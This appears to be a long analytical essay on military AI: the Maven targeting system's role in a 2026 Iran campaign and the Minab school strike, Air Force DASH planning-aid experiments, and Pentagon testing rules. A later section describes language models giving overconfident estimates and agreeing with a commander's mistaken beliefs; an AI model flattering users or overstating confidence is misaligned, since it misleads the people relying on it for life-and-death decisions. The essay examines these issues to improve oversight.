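A target such as a naval base can come from a list that intelligence staff have built up over decades, rather than from a yellow box. According to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, military AI is mostly designed to find unknown or moving targets, while people compile the lists of fixed ones. The school in Minab was almost certainly on such a list, as part of a naval compound.

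Language models let users question the system in ordinary words. They can also summarise reports, propose courses of action and look for patterns in thousands of detections over time. During the war Maven used Claude, a model made by Anthropic. Accounts of its part in targeting differ. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. These could be two descriptions of the same work, but the difference matters because an officer needs to check more when given a new site to attack than when given a summary of a known one.

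A change of model could also limit how far Maven's wartime record applies in future. After a dispute over the terms of use, the Pentagon told its suppliers to remove Claude from products they use in Pentagon work. If Palantir installs another model, the wartime results will still be some evidence of how well Maven's maps and image recognition work, but much weaker evidence about its summaries and suggestions.

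### Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days

Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said American forces used Maven to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. The first day's total averaged one target every 86 seconds, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before Maven.

Some of this speed has military value, because a mobile missile launcher may drive away while staff are still copying its position from one system to another. An extra hour of checking should usually be less of a military disadvantage for a fixed target such as a naval base, although speed can still matter there because striking many bases at once can stop the enemy from responding.

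The best public evidence of Maven's productivity comes from exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. An assessment quoted by CSIS found that the corps's targeting cell of about 20 people could match the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. For the same number of targets, the new cell had one minute of staff time for every hundred the old one had. If Cukor's estimate applied to the old cell, it spent three of those hundred minutes on analysis. So even if Maven did all the collecting, people in the new cell had only a third as much time to analyse each target.

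Cukor mentioned the figure in an interview, so the answer is very rough. The software may also do some of the analysis well. But it's hard to see how a cell could shrink that much by cutting only clerical work.

### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood on the same block as buildings that belonged to the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and its building had once been part of their base. People briefed on the military's preliminary findings told The New York Times that data from the Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building a military target. CENTCOM officers used that data to create the coordinates for a Tomahawk missile.

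The change of use was visible in satellite images. The newspaper's own review found that a fence had separated the building from the base by 2016. The watchtowers were gone, there were three public entrances, and a sports field was marked on the asphalt. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that new entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016, and that a play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. Intelligence officers are supposed to check the agency's target data against newer imagery when the data is old, but nobody had done so, and in March investigators did not yet know why.

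The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that one analyst flagged the changes in 2019, but the note was in a tool that was not connected to the systems targeting staff used, and they never saw it.

Σγούρδου's *CNN* (2026), an article for HuffPost's Greek edition, retells a CNN report that American military personnel ignored other warnings, about old data in the database. Dnevni avaz's *Žurba, zastarjeli sistemi i srezan tim za zaštitu civila* (2026) adds that senior commanders knowingly ignored such warnings, and mentions haste and cuts to a team that worked on protecting civilians. The two articles appeared within a day of each other and may rest on the same reporting, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

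The number of dead is also uncertain. In March, Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165 civilians dead, while Iranian officials reported at least 175 people dead. In November, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) put the toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Dnevni avaz counts 168 dead pupils, which conflicts with O'Connor's figure. Airwars, a group that documents civilian casualties, reports in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* that more than 100 schoolchildren died. Airwars recorded the names and ages of the dead, so its minimum for the children is probably the most reliable of these numbers.

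The official investigation has produced no public findings. After a preliminary assessment that the United States was at fault, the Pentagon opened a formal inquiry in March under a general from outside CENTCOM. Lawmakers say the general submitted a first version of the inquiry in April and CENTCOM has held it since, according to Egypt Independent. In July, lawmakers demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report that the military had delayed a related intelligence review. An official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school site, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

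O'Connor reported on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released its findings. Most of what the public knows about the causes therefore comes from unnamed officials, some of whom may be protecting their own service or agency.

### The case for human error

The officials who blamed people have a good argument. People could have put the compound on a target list without AI, and the entry was already wrong years before the war. Investigators considered whether AI or other data-processing software had caused the mistake, and officials told The New York Times that this was unlikely.

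The same thing has happened without AI. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, the CIA gave the military a wrong location based on old maps, and an American airstrike hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. CIA director George Tenet told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his staff were "spread thin".

Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would probably have avoided the Minab error. Software that compares old and new satellite images could have shown the new walls and entrance, and even an internet search might have found the school. Human reviewers normally check the targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike and can ask for such a comparison if something seems odd, but it is unclear whether anyone did so in this case.

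CENTCOM seems to have drawn a similar lesson. It has tightened its targeting procedures and now uses AI more widely to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. This could work well, especially if the software compares images for every target, not just those a person finds suspicious. But Albergotti's claim is still untested. Software that can find a new wall might also flag hundreds of harmless changes, and reviewers would have to decide which changes mattered.

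### The case against the speed

Critics can accept all of this and still hold Maven partly responsible. They can argue that even if Maven didn't misidentify the school, it contributed to the strike by letting a headquarters plan attacks faster than people could verify the entries on its target list. The New York Times notes that information sometimes goes unverified in fast-moving situations such as the opening days of a war, and Maven helped make the opening of this war ten times faster.

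Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often comes from false assumptions that nobody challenges. AI that merely copies existing military tasks "can speed up that type of error", he said. The target entry for the school was one such assumption.

But the pace on 28 February can't explain why the entry had been wrong for about a decade, or why nobody acted on the analyst's note in the seven years after it was written. In a slower war, the note would still have been in the same unconnected tool. Speed better explains why the final review failed, because reviewers with fewer targets might have looked at a recent image of each one.

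The inquiry could help settle this by establishing what happened in the last two days. If reviewers had plenty of time for the Minab compound and didn't look at new images, the officials' explanation is stronger. But if they had minutes because hundreds of other targets were waiting, the critics are right about the final check, even though the original mistake was old.

O'Connor notes that several news organisations, citing American officials, blamed an over-reliance on AI as well as old intelligence. The reports of ignored warnings complicate that explanation. If a database marked its information as out of date and commanders went ahead anyway, they relied too little on that warning, though they may still have trusted the rest of what the software showed them. It would also help to know how many entries carried such a warning, because one on three targets in a thousand should make anyone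 stop, while one on half the list might look routine.

### The software and the data on its screen

An officer who looks at a target in Maven relies on the software to process and display the information correctly, and on the information being true. At Minab, the public evidence points mainly to a problem with the information. The software could have correctly displayed a target entry that was out of date because the building had become a school ten years earlier.

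Good software may make outdated information harder to notice. An officer who once had to collect a photograph, a report and a database entry from three offices might have seen that their dates didn't match. When they all appear on one clean map, old and new information can look equally reliable. An officer who knows that Maven combines 179 sources may also assume that the information is sound if no warning appears. That would be automation bias, but there is no public evidence of what CENTCOM's officers assumed.

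Testing the software is not enough, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the software makes a mistake with one target in 1,000, while one target entry in 100 is out of date. Suppose also that 50 reviewers each work ten hours a day, for a total of 500 hours.

| | 100 targets a day | 1,000 targets a day |
|---|---|---|
| Errors from the software | 0.1 | 1 |
| Errors from old entries | 1 | 10 |
| Review time for each target | 5 hours | 30 minutes |

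A test of the software would correctly find it 99.9% reliable but would miss ten of every eleven errors. At the higher pace, reviewers have to find ten times as many errors with a tenth of the time for each target. If the force was going to attack every target on the list eventually, a faster campaign doesn't increase the number of wrong entries, but it leaves less time to find them before the missile is launched.

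For fixed targets, a commander needs to know both Maven's test results and the date of the most recent image that someone checked. A rule could keep an entry from going forward for approval unless someone had compared it with an image from, say, the past month. This would have caught the school if the reviewer had recognised what the image showed. It would be less useful for a launcher that had arrived an hour earlier, because the main risk there is that the software or the analyst misreads a new image.

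### What officials count as success

Stanley told a House subcommittee in May 2026 that Maven and a related data platform had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds" (*Written Statement for the Record*, 2026). Elsewhere in the statement, he said the time needed to synchronise targeting in CENTCOM's region had fallen from weeks to hours. The two figures presumably describe different tasks, but he doesn't define either. He also reported more than 50,000 users, and a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that classified use had risen 89% in a month.

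These figures show that the system could handle a very large workload and that people chose or were told to use it. They don't show how many of the 13,000 targets were correctly identified, or how many civilians died. Yet more than two months after the strike on the school, Stanley told Congress that the question was "not whether it works" but how to extend it to more than three million users. The Pentagon had decided in March to make Maven a permanent acquisition programme.

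The number of targets is a limited measure even of military success. In July, according to sources that O'Connor cites, CENTCOM's commander told officials in Washington that the list of designated targets in Iran had been "mostly exhausted". In late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued to O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. He was mainly criticizing the leaders, since Maven's job was to help find and strike targets, and it may have done that well.

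There are some published accuracy figures, but they are old. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are more useful to a commander than a count of users because someone checked the output against a correct answer and recorded the conditions. Like the imaginary classifier in smoke, Maven might deserve much less trust in those conditions than its overall score suggests.

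CSIS reports that Maven has improved dramatically since 2024, so 60% probably understates what it can do now. Even at that rate it could have been useful, because it can search video that nobody would otherwise watch, and an analyst can correct its labels. But the figures measure how well it recognises objects in images, not whether a building on an old list is still a naval facility.

### Did Maven reduce civilian harm?

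Supporters of Maven also say that it protects civilians by making targeting more accurate. In November 2026, The Intercept and Airwars published an investigation of that claim, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm or improved accuracy. Shabibi compared the history of Maven's use with what is known about civilian harm, and drew on new research showing that the military had fielded many AI targeting systems years before the public knew of them.

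One of its cases is from October 2019, when American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, leader of the Islamic State group, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven's software detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor, Barakat, said he and two friends were on their way home from work at an olive press. Both friends died and he lost an arm. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

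If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly found a vehicle and the commander wrongly treated it as a threat. The detection would count as a success in an accuracy test for detecting vehicles. The case shows how a machine can lead people to a target they would otherwise have overlooked, but one strike can't show whether Maven raised or lowered civilian harm overall.

The article's title makes a stronger claim than its finding. A lack of evidence that Maven reduced harm is not evidence that it increased harm, and a rise in deaths after its introduction could have other causes. Suppose software lowers the average number of civilians killed per strike from 0.10 to 0.05 in open country and from 1.0 to 0.8 in cities, but the fighting moves and the share of strikes in cities rises from 10% to 50%. The overall average would still rise, from 0.19 to about 0.43 civilians killed per strike.

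| | Open country | Cities | Share of strikes in cities | Average deaths per strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 0.10 | 1.0 | 10% | 0.19 |
| After the software | 0.05 | 0.8 | 50% | 0.425 |

The average more than doubles even though the software made strikes safer in both places. A move from cities to open country could also make harmful software look beneficial. So comparing deaths before and after Maven can't by itself separate the effect of AI from changes in the fighting, the rules for strikes or the weapons. Researchers would need to know which strikes used Maven and compare them with similar strikes that didn't.

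Uncertain dates make it harder to compare strikes before and after the military adopted AI. If the military was using AI years earlier than the public knew, some strikes that outsiders counted as "before" already involved it. Mixing the two groups would tend to hide any difference between them, good or bad.

As with Lavender's error rate, a lower rate of deaths per strike can still mean more deaths in total if the software makes many more strikes possible. Whether to blame Maven for the extra strikes depends on whether commanders would have carried them out without it, by slower means or over a longer period. Given CSIS's estimate of what was possible before, Maven probably made possible at least some of the 1,000 strikes on the first day in Iran.

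The investigation still counts against the claim that Maven has protected civilians. The military is in the best position to know which strikes used the software and what they hit, so it should carry more of the burden of proof. Lewis told O'Connor that unless someone assesses the effects afterwards, nobody can say whether the tools are making things better or worse. He added that militaries rarely ask for features that would help prevent civilian harm.

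### Whether approval is still a check

Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). This appears to have been the hearing announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The five witnesses on the commission's list included Feldstein and representatives of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. None came from the Pentagon or Palantir, so the hearing was a better test of the critics' argument than of the military's answer.

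Feldstein made his version of the argument to O'Connor two months later. He said operators have very little time to review each target, so mistakes will get through. Because the software combines so much of the intelligence, he said, a single design flaw can affect many recommendations at once.

Stanley said at the conference Breaking Defense covered that people and machines both make mistakes and should check each other. The machine processes data quickly, while a person considers the context and the legal position. Jack Shanahan, another former head of Project Maven, also wants a balance between people and machines, but told Albergotti there was a risk of "short-circuiting critical human review".

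Stanley's plan can work only if the person can discover that the machine's information is wrong. A commander who sees only the target entry for the Minab compound could study it for an hour and still approve the strike. A commander who also has a recent photograph might notice the error in a few minutes. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a similar problem. Reviewers need both a second source and enough time to use it.

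The military could test whether its reviewers have both. In an exercise, it could add outdated entries to a target list without telling the reviewers, then count how many they catch at 100 targets a day and at 1,000. The list should also include plenty of valid targets, because a team that rejected everything would catch every bad entry. If reviewers caught a much smaller share of the errors at the higher pace, commanders would know roughly how many targets their staff could handle before approval became a formality.

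## AI planning aids: advice that cannot be marked right or wrong

A recent photograph could have shown that the target entry at Minab was outdated. No such check exists for a plan of attack, because its success depends partly on what the enemy does next. Yet military staffs now want AI to draft plans as well as find targets. In a US Air Force experiment in 2025, evaluators judged 97% of the best software tool's plans workable, compared with 48% of the plans people wrote. A workable plan can still be a bad one, and the headline figures omit much of what a commander would need to know before relying on the tool.

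### The DASH experiments

The Air Force calls the series DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. It brings software developers together with air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The first sprint was a two-week event for American and Canadian crews in April 2025, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* (2025).

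DASH-2, in July, was about choosing the best available weapon for a target. According to Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, developers from six companies and one military team first watched crews work without software, then built tools and tested them. The final runs compared people working without the tools with people using them. DASH-3, in the autumn, was about producing whole courses of action, such as a plan to protect a disabled Navy vessel. American, Canadian and British crews took part.

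| | DASH-2 | DASH-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for people alone | About 16 minutes for 3 plans | About 19 minutes |
| Time for software | About 8 seconds for 10 plans | Under 1 minute |
| People's plans judged viable | Not given | 48% |
| Software's plans judged viable | About 70% for one tool | 97% for the best tool |

Officials gave different figures for the software's speed in DASH-2. The times in the table come from Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team that ran it. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates from them that the software produced plans at 400 times the human rate. But in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Colonel John Ohlund, the team's director, said it was 16 times as fast. He may have averaged several tools or measured a different part of the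 work.

They also described the quality of the plans differently. Ohlund said the software's error rates were similar to people's. Claude was more cautious in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, saying the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". His example was a tool that proposed an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud.

Both descriptions could be accurate if people also made many mistakes. But even with equal error rates, the software's plans would take more work to check because there are so many. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. If 70% were valid, about 90 of each 300 would be unsound. A crew can examine three plans one by one, but with 300 it has to rely on the software's ranking. Neither official said how often the few plans at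 the top of the list were sound, which would be the most useful figure.

### How much the 97% figure proves

The DASH-3 result comes from Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official account that quotes Ohlund. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) attributes the evaluation to the Air Force, but neither Henley nor Ohlund identifies the judges or explains what counted as "viable and tactically valid". It also matters whether the judges knew which plans came from software, because the Air Force was hoping for a good result.

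The 97% is the score of the best of seven tools, and the best of several scores is partly luck. If all seven were equally good, with 85% of their plans viable, and the judges looked at 20 plans from each, the highest score would still average about 95%. Luck could explain some of the winner's lead over the other tools, but not much of the gap between 97% and 48%, unless the judges looked at very few plans.

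The conditions the crews worked under explain that gap better. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the organisers had deliberately taken the crews outside their normal training and put them under stress. The crews received about 20 pages of documents beforehand and had an hour to solve problems involving ships, satellites and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People forgot or misremembered what they had read, while the best software did not. So 48% is probably a poor guide to how well experienced planners do on familiar work.

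The winning company had also reformatted the spreadsheets and rewritten the narrative documents so its software could use them. In a war, somebody would have to do that again whenever the information changed. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that writing courses of action was only one of 13 steps towards a plan a force could carry out.

Weather is an important gap in this evidence, given the mistake Claude described. SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* reports an officer's statement that weather data was a key focus of DASH-3, but Ohlund told Henley it was not a primary one. The simulation could not fully include weather, so organisers announced effects such as closed airfields themselves. The crews therefore had to cope with weather, but the 97% figure is little evidence that the software had learned to allow for clouds.

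A follow-up in May 2026 linked three kinds of tool, which identified objects, matched them with weapons or other resources, and wrote courses of action. Captain Adam Sochia says in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task and could now finish five or six. Linking tools can also compound their errors. If each were right 90% of the time and nobody caught a mistake, about 73% of the final plans would be error-free (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Ohlund said the analysis was still under way. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, describes what seems to be the same event but does not report what share of the plans were viable.

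### Pfaff's argument for "fit"

Even complete DASH results would cover only part of what makes a plan good. A plan can have enough fuel, suitable weapons and realistic timing and still fail because it misjudges the enemy. Pfaff, who directs a research department at the US Army War College, thinks this calls for a different basis for trust.

He argues that past accuracy is a sensible reason to trust AI that labels vehicles, because an operator can in principle find out whether a label is right and engineers can retrain the software if it isn't. Nobody can check a plan this way before using it, and even the outcome may not show whether the plan was good. A plan may fail despite being the best one available, or succeed even though the AI based it on a meaningless pattern in the data.

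Pfaff borrows the economists John Kay and Mervyn King's distinction between puzzles, which have a right answer that more data usually helps to find, and mysteries, which have no objectively correct answer however much data there is. Pfaff counts enemy intent and future courses of action as mysteries, and concludes that a commander can't use a record of accuracy to decide whether to act on AI advice about them.

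He also argues that the software is the wrong thing to judge. In a headquarters, people, software, maps and procedures together turn data into an understanding of the situation, so a commander should ask whether the whole arrangement suits the mission and the surroundings. He calls this "fit" and divides it into three parts:

- Representational fit is whether the team detects what matters and presents it clearly, without too much effort.
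- Inferential fit is whether it produces plausible and coherent explanations that suit the context and help people decide what to do.
- Adaptive fit is whether those explanations lead to timely decisions, and whether the team changes its mind when events contradict it.

The staff would assess all three in every round of decisions and watch for signs that its understanding was drifting from events. The staff would not have to be right every time. Pfaff compares it to a predator, which needs to catch only enough prey to survive.

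### Can anyone measure fit without a record?

The predator comparison supports keeping records, because how much prey an animal catches is a record of its performance. Each part of fit needs a similar record. To know whether a team detects what matters, someone must compare its picture of the situation with what was really there. To know whether it adapts well, someone must note when the situation changed, when the team noticed and what it did next. Without these records, staff may call the fit good only because they feel comfortable with their software.

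Pfaff is right that a single result is weak evidence about a plan, but he overstates how impenetrable the mysteries are. Most plans contain many puzzles, such as whether an aircraft has enough fuel or whether a missile's sensor works in cloud. DASH-3's measure of viability probably covered mainly such questions. There is little reason to trust a tool on harder questions if it gets these wrong, though a tool that gets them right may still be wrong about the enemy.

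Many forecasts can be checked too. If software predicts an attack in the north within three days, the staff will know on the fourth day whether it came. Predictions of intent are harder to check, because an enemy may cancel an attack after seeing the defenders move. In an exercise, though, the team playing the enemy can write down its intentions in advance, and evaluators can compare them with the forecast afterwards. Real enemies may behave differently.

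Pfaff's argument is strongest for the remaining case, the choice between plans. Evaluators couldn't mark any single plan right or wrong, because a good plan can still fail. But they can run the same exercise many times with different crews, some using the software and some not, and vary what the enemy does. This could show whether crews with the software tend to do better.

Fit can't replace a performance record, but it changes what the record should include. DASH-3's headline compares plans from software with plans from people, but a commander most needs to know how good the final plans are when people choose and revise them with the software's help. The Air Force had planned to study this. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Request for Proposal (RFP) for Transformational Model* (2025) included among the experiment's core questions how accurate the human-machine team's decisions were,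 how many opportunities for a decision it missed, and how confident the operator was in its solution. Publishing confidence alongside accuracy would show whether operators were more confident when the team was right.

Inferential fit has a more serious weakness. Pfaff wants explanations to be plausible and coherent and to avoid spurious correlations. A language model can write a plausible, coherent page about almost anything, and while a tired staff can judge those two qualities by reading the page, it can't tell that way whether the explanation relies on spurious correlations.

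### How a language model's behaviour affects trust

A language model produces text by repeatedly choosing likely next words, so it can describe a bad plan as smoothly as a good one. When a human planner's briefing is hesitant or muddled, the thinking behind it is often weak. A commander used to noticing such clues may take a model's clear prose as a sign of sound reasoning.

DefenseScoop reported that the DASH-2 tools often gave reasons for their rankings, which made battle managers more confident. That is useful if the reasons for bad recommendations are visibly worse. Otherwise, operators become more confident in good and bad recommendations alike. Seeing a tool fail repeatedly may not stop operators from trusting it, since the students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues often followed a persuasive chatbot that had kept getting things wrong.

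A model can also state how confident it is, but unless someone has compared its stated confidence with results, the number may be only plausible text. If 65 of 100 forecasts it calls 90% likely come true, the model is overconfident on that set. A common way to score forecasts is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

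| Probability stated for every forecast | Average score when 65 of 100 come true |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.29 |
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 65% | 0.23 |

The overconfident forecaster is right about two thirds of the time but scores worse than someone who says "fifty-fifty" every time. A commander who hears "90%" may commit the whole reserve when he or she might have held some of it back on hearing "65%".

Language models also tend to agree with the user, partly because developers train them on people's ratings and people often prefer answers that support their own views. Suppose a commander expects an attack from the north, and such expectations are right half the time. A model agrees with 90% of the correct expectations and 70% of the wrong ones. Its agreement raises the chance that the commander is right from 50% to only about 56%. Agreement from an independent adviser who is right 80% of the time would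 raise it to 80%. A commander who mistakes the model for such an adviser will give its agreement far too much weight.

Planning software should follow the commander's aims, as a staff should, and the DASH-2 tools did this by ranking their recommendations according to the commander's intent. It becomes a problem when the software's forecasts of the enemy also follow the commander's beliefs. Staff could test for this by giving a model the same intelligence twice, once with a note that the commander expects an attack from the north and once with a note that the commander expects one from the south. If the forecast changes with the note, its agreement with the commander is little evidence that the commander is right.

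The Air Force has given more attention to invented facts, often called hallucinations. Ohlund told Henley that his team observed none during DASH-3, but warned that models without training in military jargon and acronyms might still produce them. The tools worked from a fixed set of documents, which makes invention less likely. It's unclear how many plans the team checked closely. If it examined 100 and found no invented facts, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, or nine plans in a batch of 300.

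The infrared weapon in DASH-2 shows that checking a plan for invented facts isn't enough. The War Zone's headline mentions hallucinations, but the tool in Claude's example had failed to account for the weather. The weapon and target could both be real and every sentence in the plan true, so a reviewer would have to think of the weather to find the mistake. That takes more expertise than checking whether a named unit exists.

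DASH is some of the closest military evidence on these problems. Officials reported on invented facts, but not on whether the tools' stated confidence matched their accuracy or how often the tools agreed with a mistaken user. Tests of both would be easy to add to the next experiment.

### What airmen and leaders wanted in September 2026

The Air Force is looking beyond tools that offer a list of plans to AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own. Tucker (2026) reports in *Will airmen trust AI?* that making leaders and operators comfortable with agents will require "new doctrine, training, and permissions". Doctrine would have to specify which jobs a staff gives to an agent, and permissions would determine what data it can access and what it can do without approval. All three seem necessary, but an agent with clear permissions can still give bad advice.

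The most detailed comments on trust at an Air Force conference that month came from industry. Barrett (2026), in *‘It’s not science fiction’*, quotes Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of the weapons company Epirus, on defence against drone swarms. Hiatt said an officer with only seconds to act must know that a directed-energy weapon will stop the drones with little collateral damage, and that using it will save scarce interceptors. He expects people to start inside the decision loop and eventually move outside it. He has an obvious interest in customers trusting such weapons, but he is right that there may be no time to build trust once an attack begins.

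His example is also a much easier case than planning, because test firings can quickly produce a clear record, as the Auto GCAS saves did. Trust that airmen gain by watching AI shoot down drones shouldn't count for much when another system recommends which base to defend.

First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who used the DASH tools, told Henley that she began as a sceptic. She said some outputs were "about 80% solutions", and her trust grew because they gave her something to build on, even though they weren't perfect. That seems reasonable, since she knew the drafts needed work. However, she was speaking in an official press article, where people who stayed sceptical were less likely to appear. The War Zone reports that in an earlier test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, at least one pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him.

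### Does a planning aid weaken judgement or widen it?

AI is valuable because it takes over mental work, but Pfaff warns that commanders who use these tools every day may lose the ability to do that work themselves, and may find it too difficult to regain when they need it. A commander who no longer drafts plans may be a poor judge of the software's drafts, so the human check could weaken over time even if the software stayed the same.

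Ohlund's description of where the work is heading makes this more plausible. He told SIGNAL Media that with a human "in the loop", people help create the options. With a human "on the loop", the computer makes and ranks all the recommendations and leaves people "some final decisions". Choosing from a ranked list gives people less practice in working out what the options are.

Supporters of planning aids reply that people consider only a narrow range of options on their own. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that when he needs to investigate something, he automatically thinks of aircraft such as the RC-135, which gathers intelligence. A satellite might do the job without putting a crew in danger. He thinks the point of matching tools is to suggest things "you wouldn't have otherwise thought of". Such suggestions could improve the judgement of an air battle manager who knows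 little about ships or satellites.

The exercise itself may deserve part of the credit, though. Several battle managers told DefenseScoop that having ships, satellites and cyber capabilities in the scenario had made them aware of options outside the Air Force, and a good instructor without AI might have had some of the same effect. A large number of plans is also weak evidence of variety. If 290 of 300 plans send the same bomber along slightly different routes, those 290 give the commander little more choice than one of them would.

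Both views could be right, because software could improve today's plan while leaving the planner less able to write next year's. The effect may depend largely on when people see the software's suggestions. Nguyen used the AI's draft as a starting point, which saves time but may keep a crew from thinking of anything very different. A crew that first writes down its own view of the enemy and a rough plan keeps practising those skills, and can still check the AI's draft for anything it forgot, such as a satellite. This might take several minutes, so it suits a headquarters planning tomorrow's operations better than a crew under attack.

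The Air Force could measure both effects by giving some crews a planning aid for six months while similar crews worked without one, then taking it away and setting both groups the same unfamiliar problems. If the crews that had used the aid thought of more good options than the other crews, they would have learned from the software. If they thought of fewer, or missed planning flaws that the other crews caught, Pfaff's worry would be justified.

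## The Pentagon's rules for giving AI a larger role

In January 2026, a Pentagon strategy set a target of deploying the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. If the Pentagon met that target, a planning aid would go through several versions of its language model during a six-month trial. Older rules still require testing, and a presidential memorandum in June ordered the national security agencies to make sure their AI is reliable. But neither document sets out how much evidence an AI adviser needs before it gets an expanded role, meaning more tasks, a faster pace or lighter human review.

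### Testing duties for weapons and for advice

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) summarises the rules in place before 2026. Instruction 5000.89 requires testing during development and under realistic operational conditions. Directive 3000.09 adds stricter requirements for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. Senior officials must review such a weapon before formal development and again before troops receive it.

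The directive also requires testing after any change to a weapon that has passed its first operational tests, to confirm that critical safety features still work. The service that owns the weapon must watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more tests. A rule like this would have been appropriate for the imagined vehicle classifier when it was used in smoke.

However, software that only recommends a target doesn't meet the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, because a person still decides whether to attack. The guidebook also excludes "human decision aids that do not physically act". A companion guidebook covers AI-enabled systems more generally, and the basic testing instruction still applies. But retesting requirements seem weaker for a targeting aid than for a weapon that fires by itself, even though a mistake by either could kill the same people.

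The guidebook describes a sensible way to expand a system's role, called task-based certification. Testers approve a system for a few specific tasks and add others as it improves. They withhold approval for any task on which it hasn't proved trustworthy enough. A system that reads satellite images well, for example, would still need separate approval to rank targets. This is advice for testers, though, and commanders don't have to follow it.

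### The January strategy

The Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense, issued its AI strategy on 9 January. Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in it that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He made the 30-day target a primary criterion for buying future models.

He also set up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can "waive non-statutory requirements", meaning those that Congress has not imposed by law. This power appears to cover much of the testing policy above, which consists largely of the department's own instructions and directives.

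It's less clear whether Hegseth sees testing itself as a barrier. The strategy calls for eliminating "blockers" to data sharing, "test and evaluation and certification", and other activities, then refers to "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". The first part could mean that he wants to make tests easier to arrange, and the second that tests are among the policies in the way. In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he called barriers in these areas "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", which fits either reading. A board could remove barriers by finding testers more computers or by cancelling their tests, and the results would be very different.

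Future funding for each system will depend mainly on measures of its use and its "mission impact". Mission impact could include accuracy, but the strategy leaves the details to the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office. Use is much easier to count. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, reports that the number of personnel using commercial AI tools rose from 80,000 in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026, but that it's still unclear whether the work is any good.

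The department's own testers had warned about targets of this kind four months before the strategy appeared. Their guidebook cites Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If a unit's funding depends on how much its staff use the software, they have a reason to open it more often, whether or not it helps.

### What NSPM-11 added

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. Two of its four pillars are adoption, which requires agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and assurance, which requires them to test AI systems rigorously and make sure they are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable".

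The memorandum defines reliability as performing as required "under given conditions", and robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended conditions. When a commander wants to move a system to a new region, results from the old region show that it was reliable there, but they may not show that it is robust.

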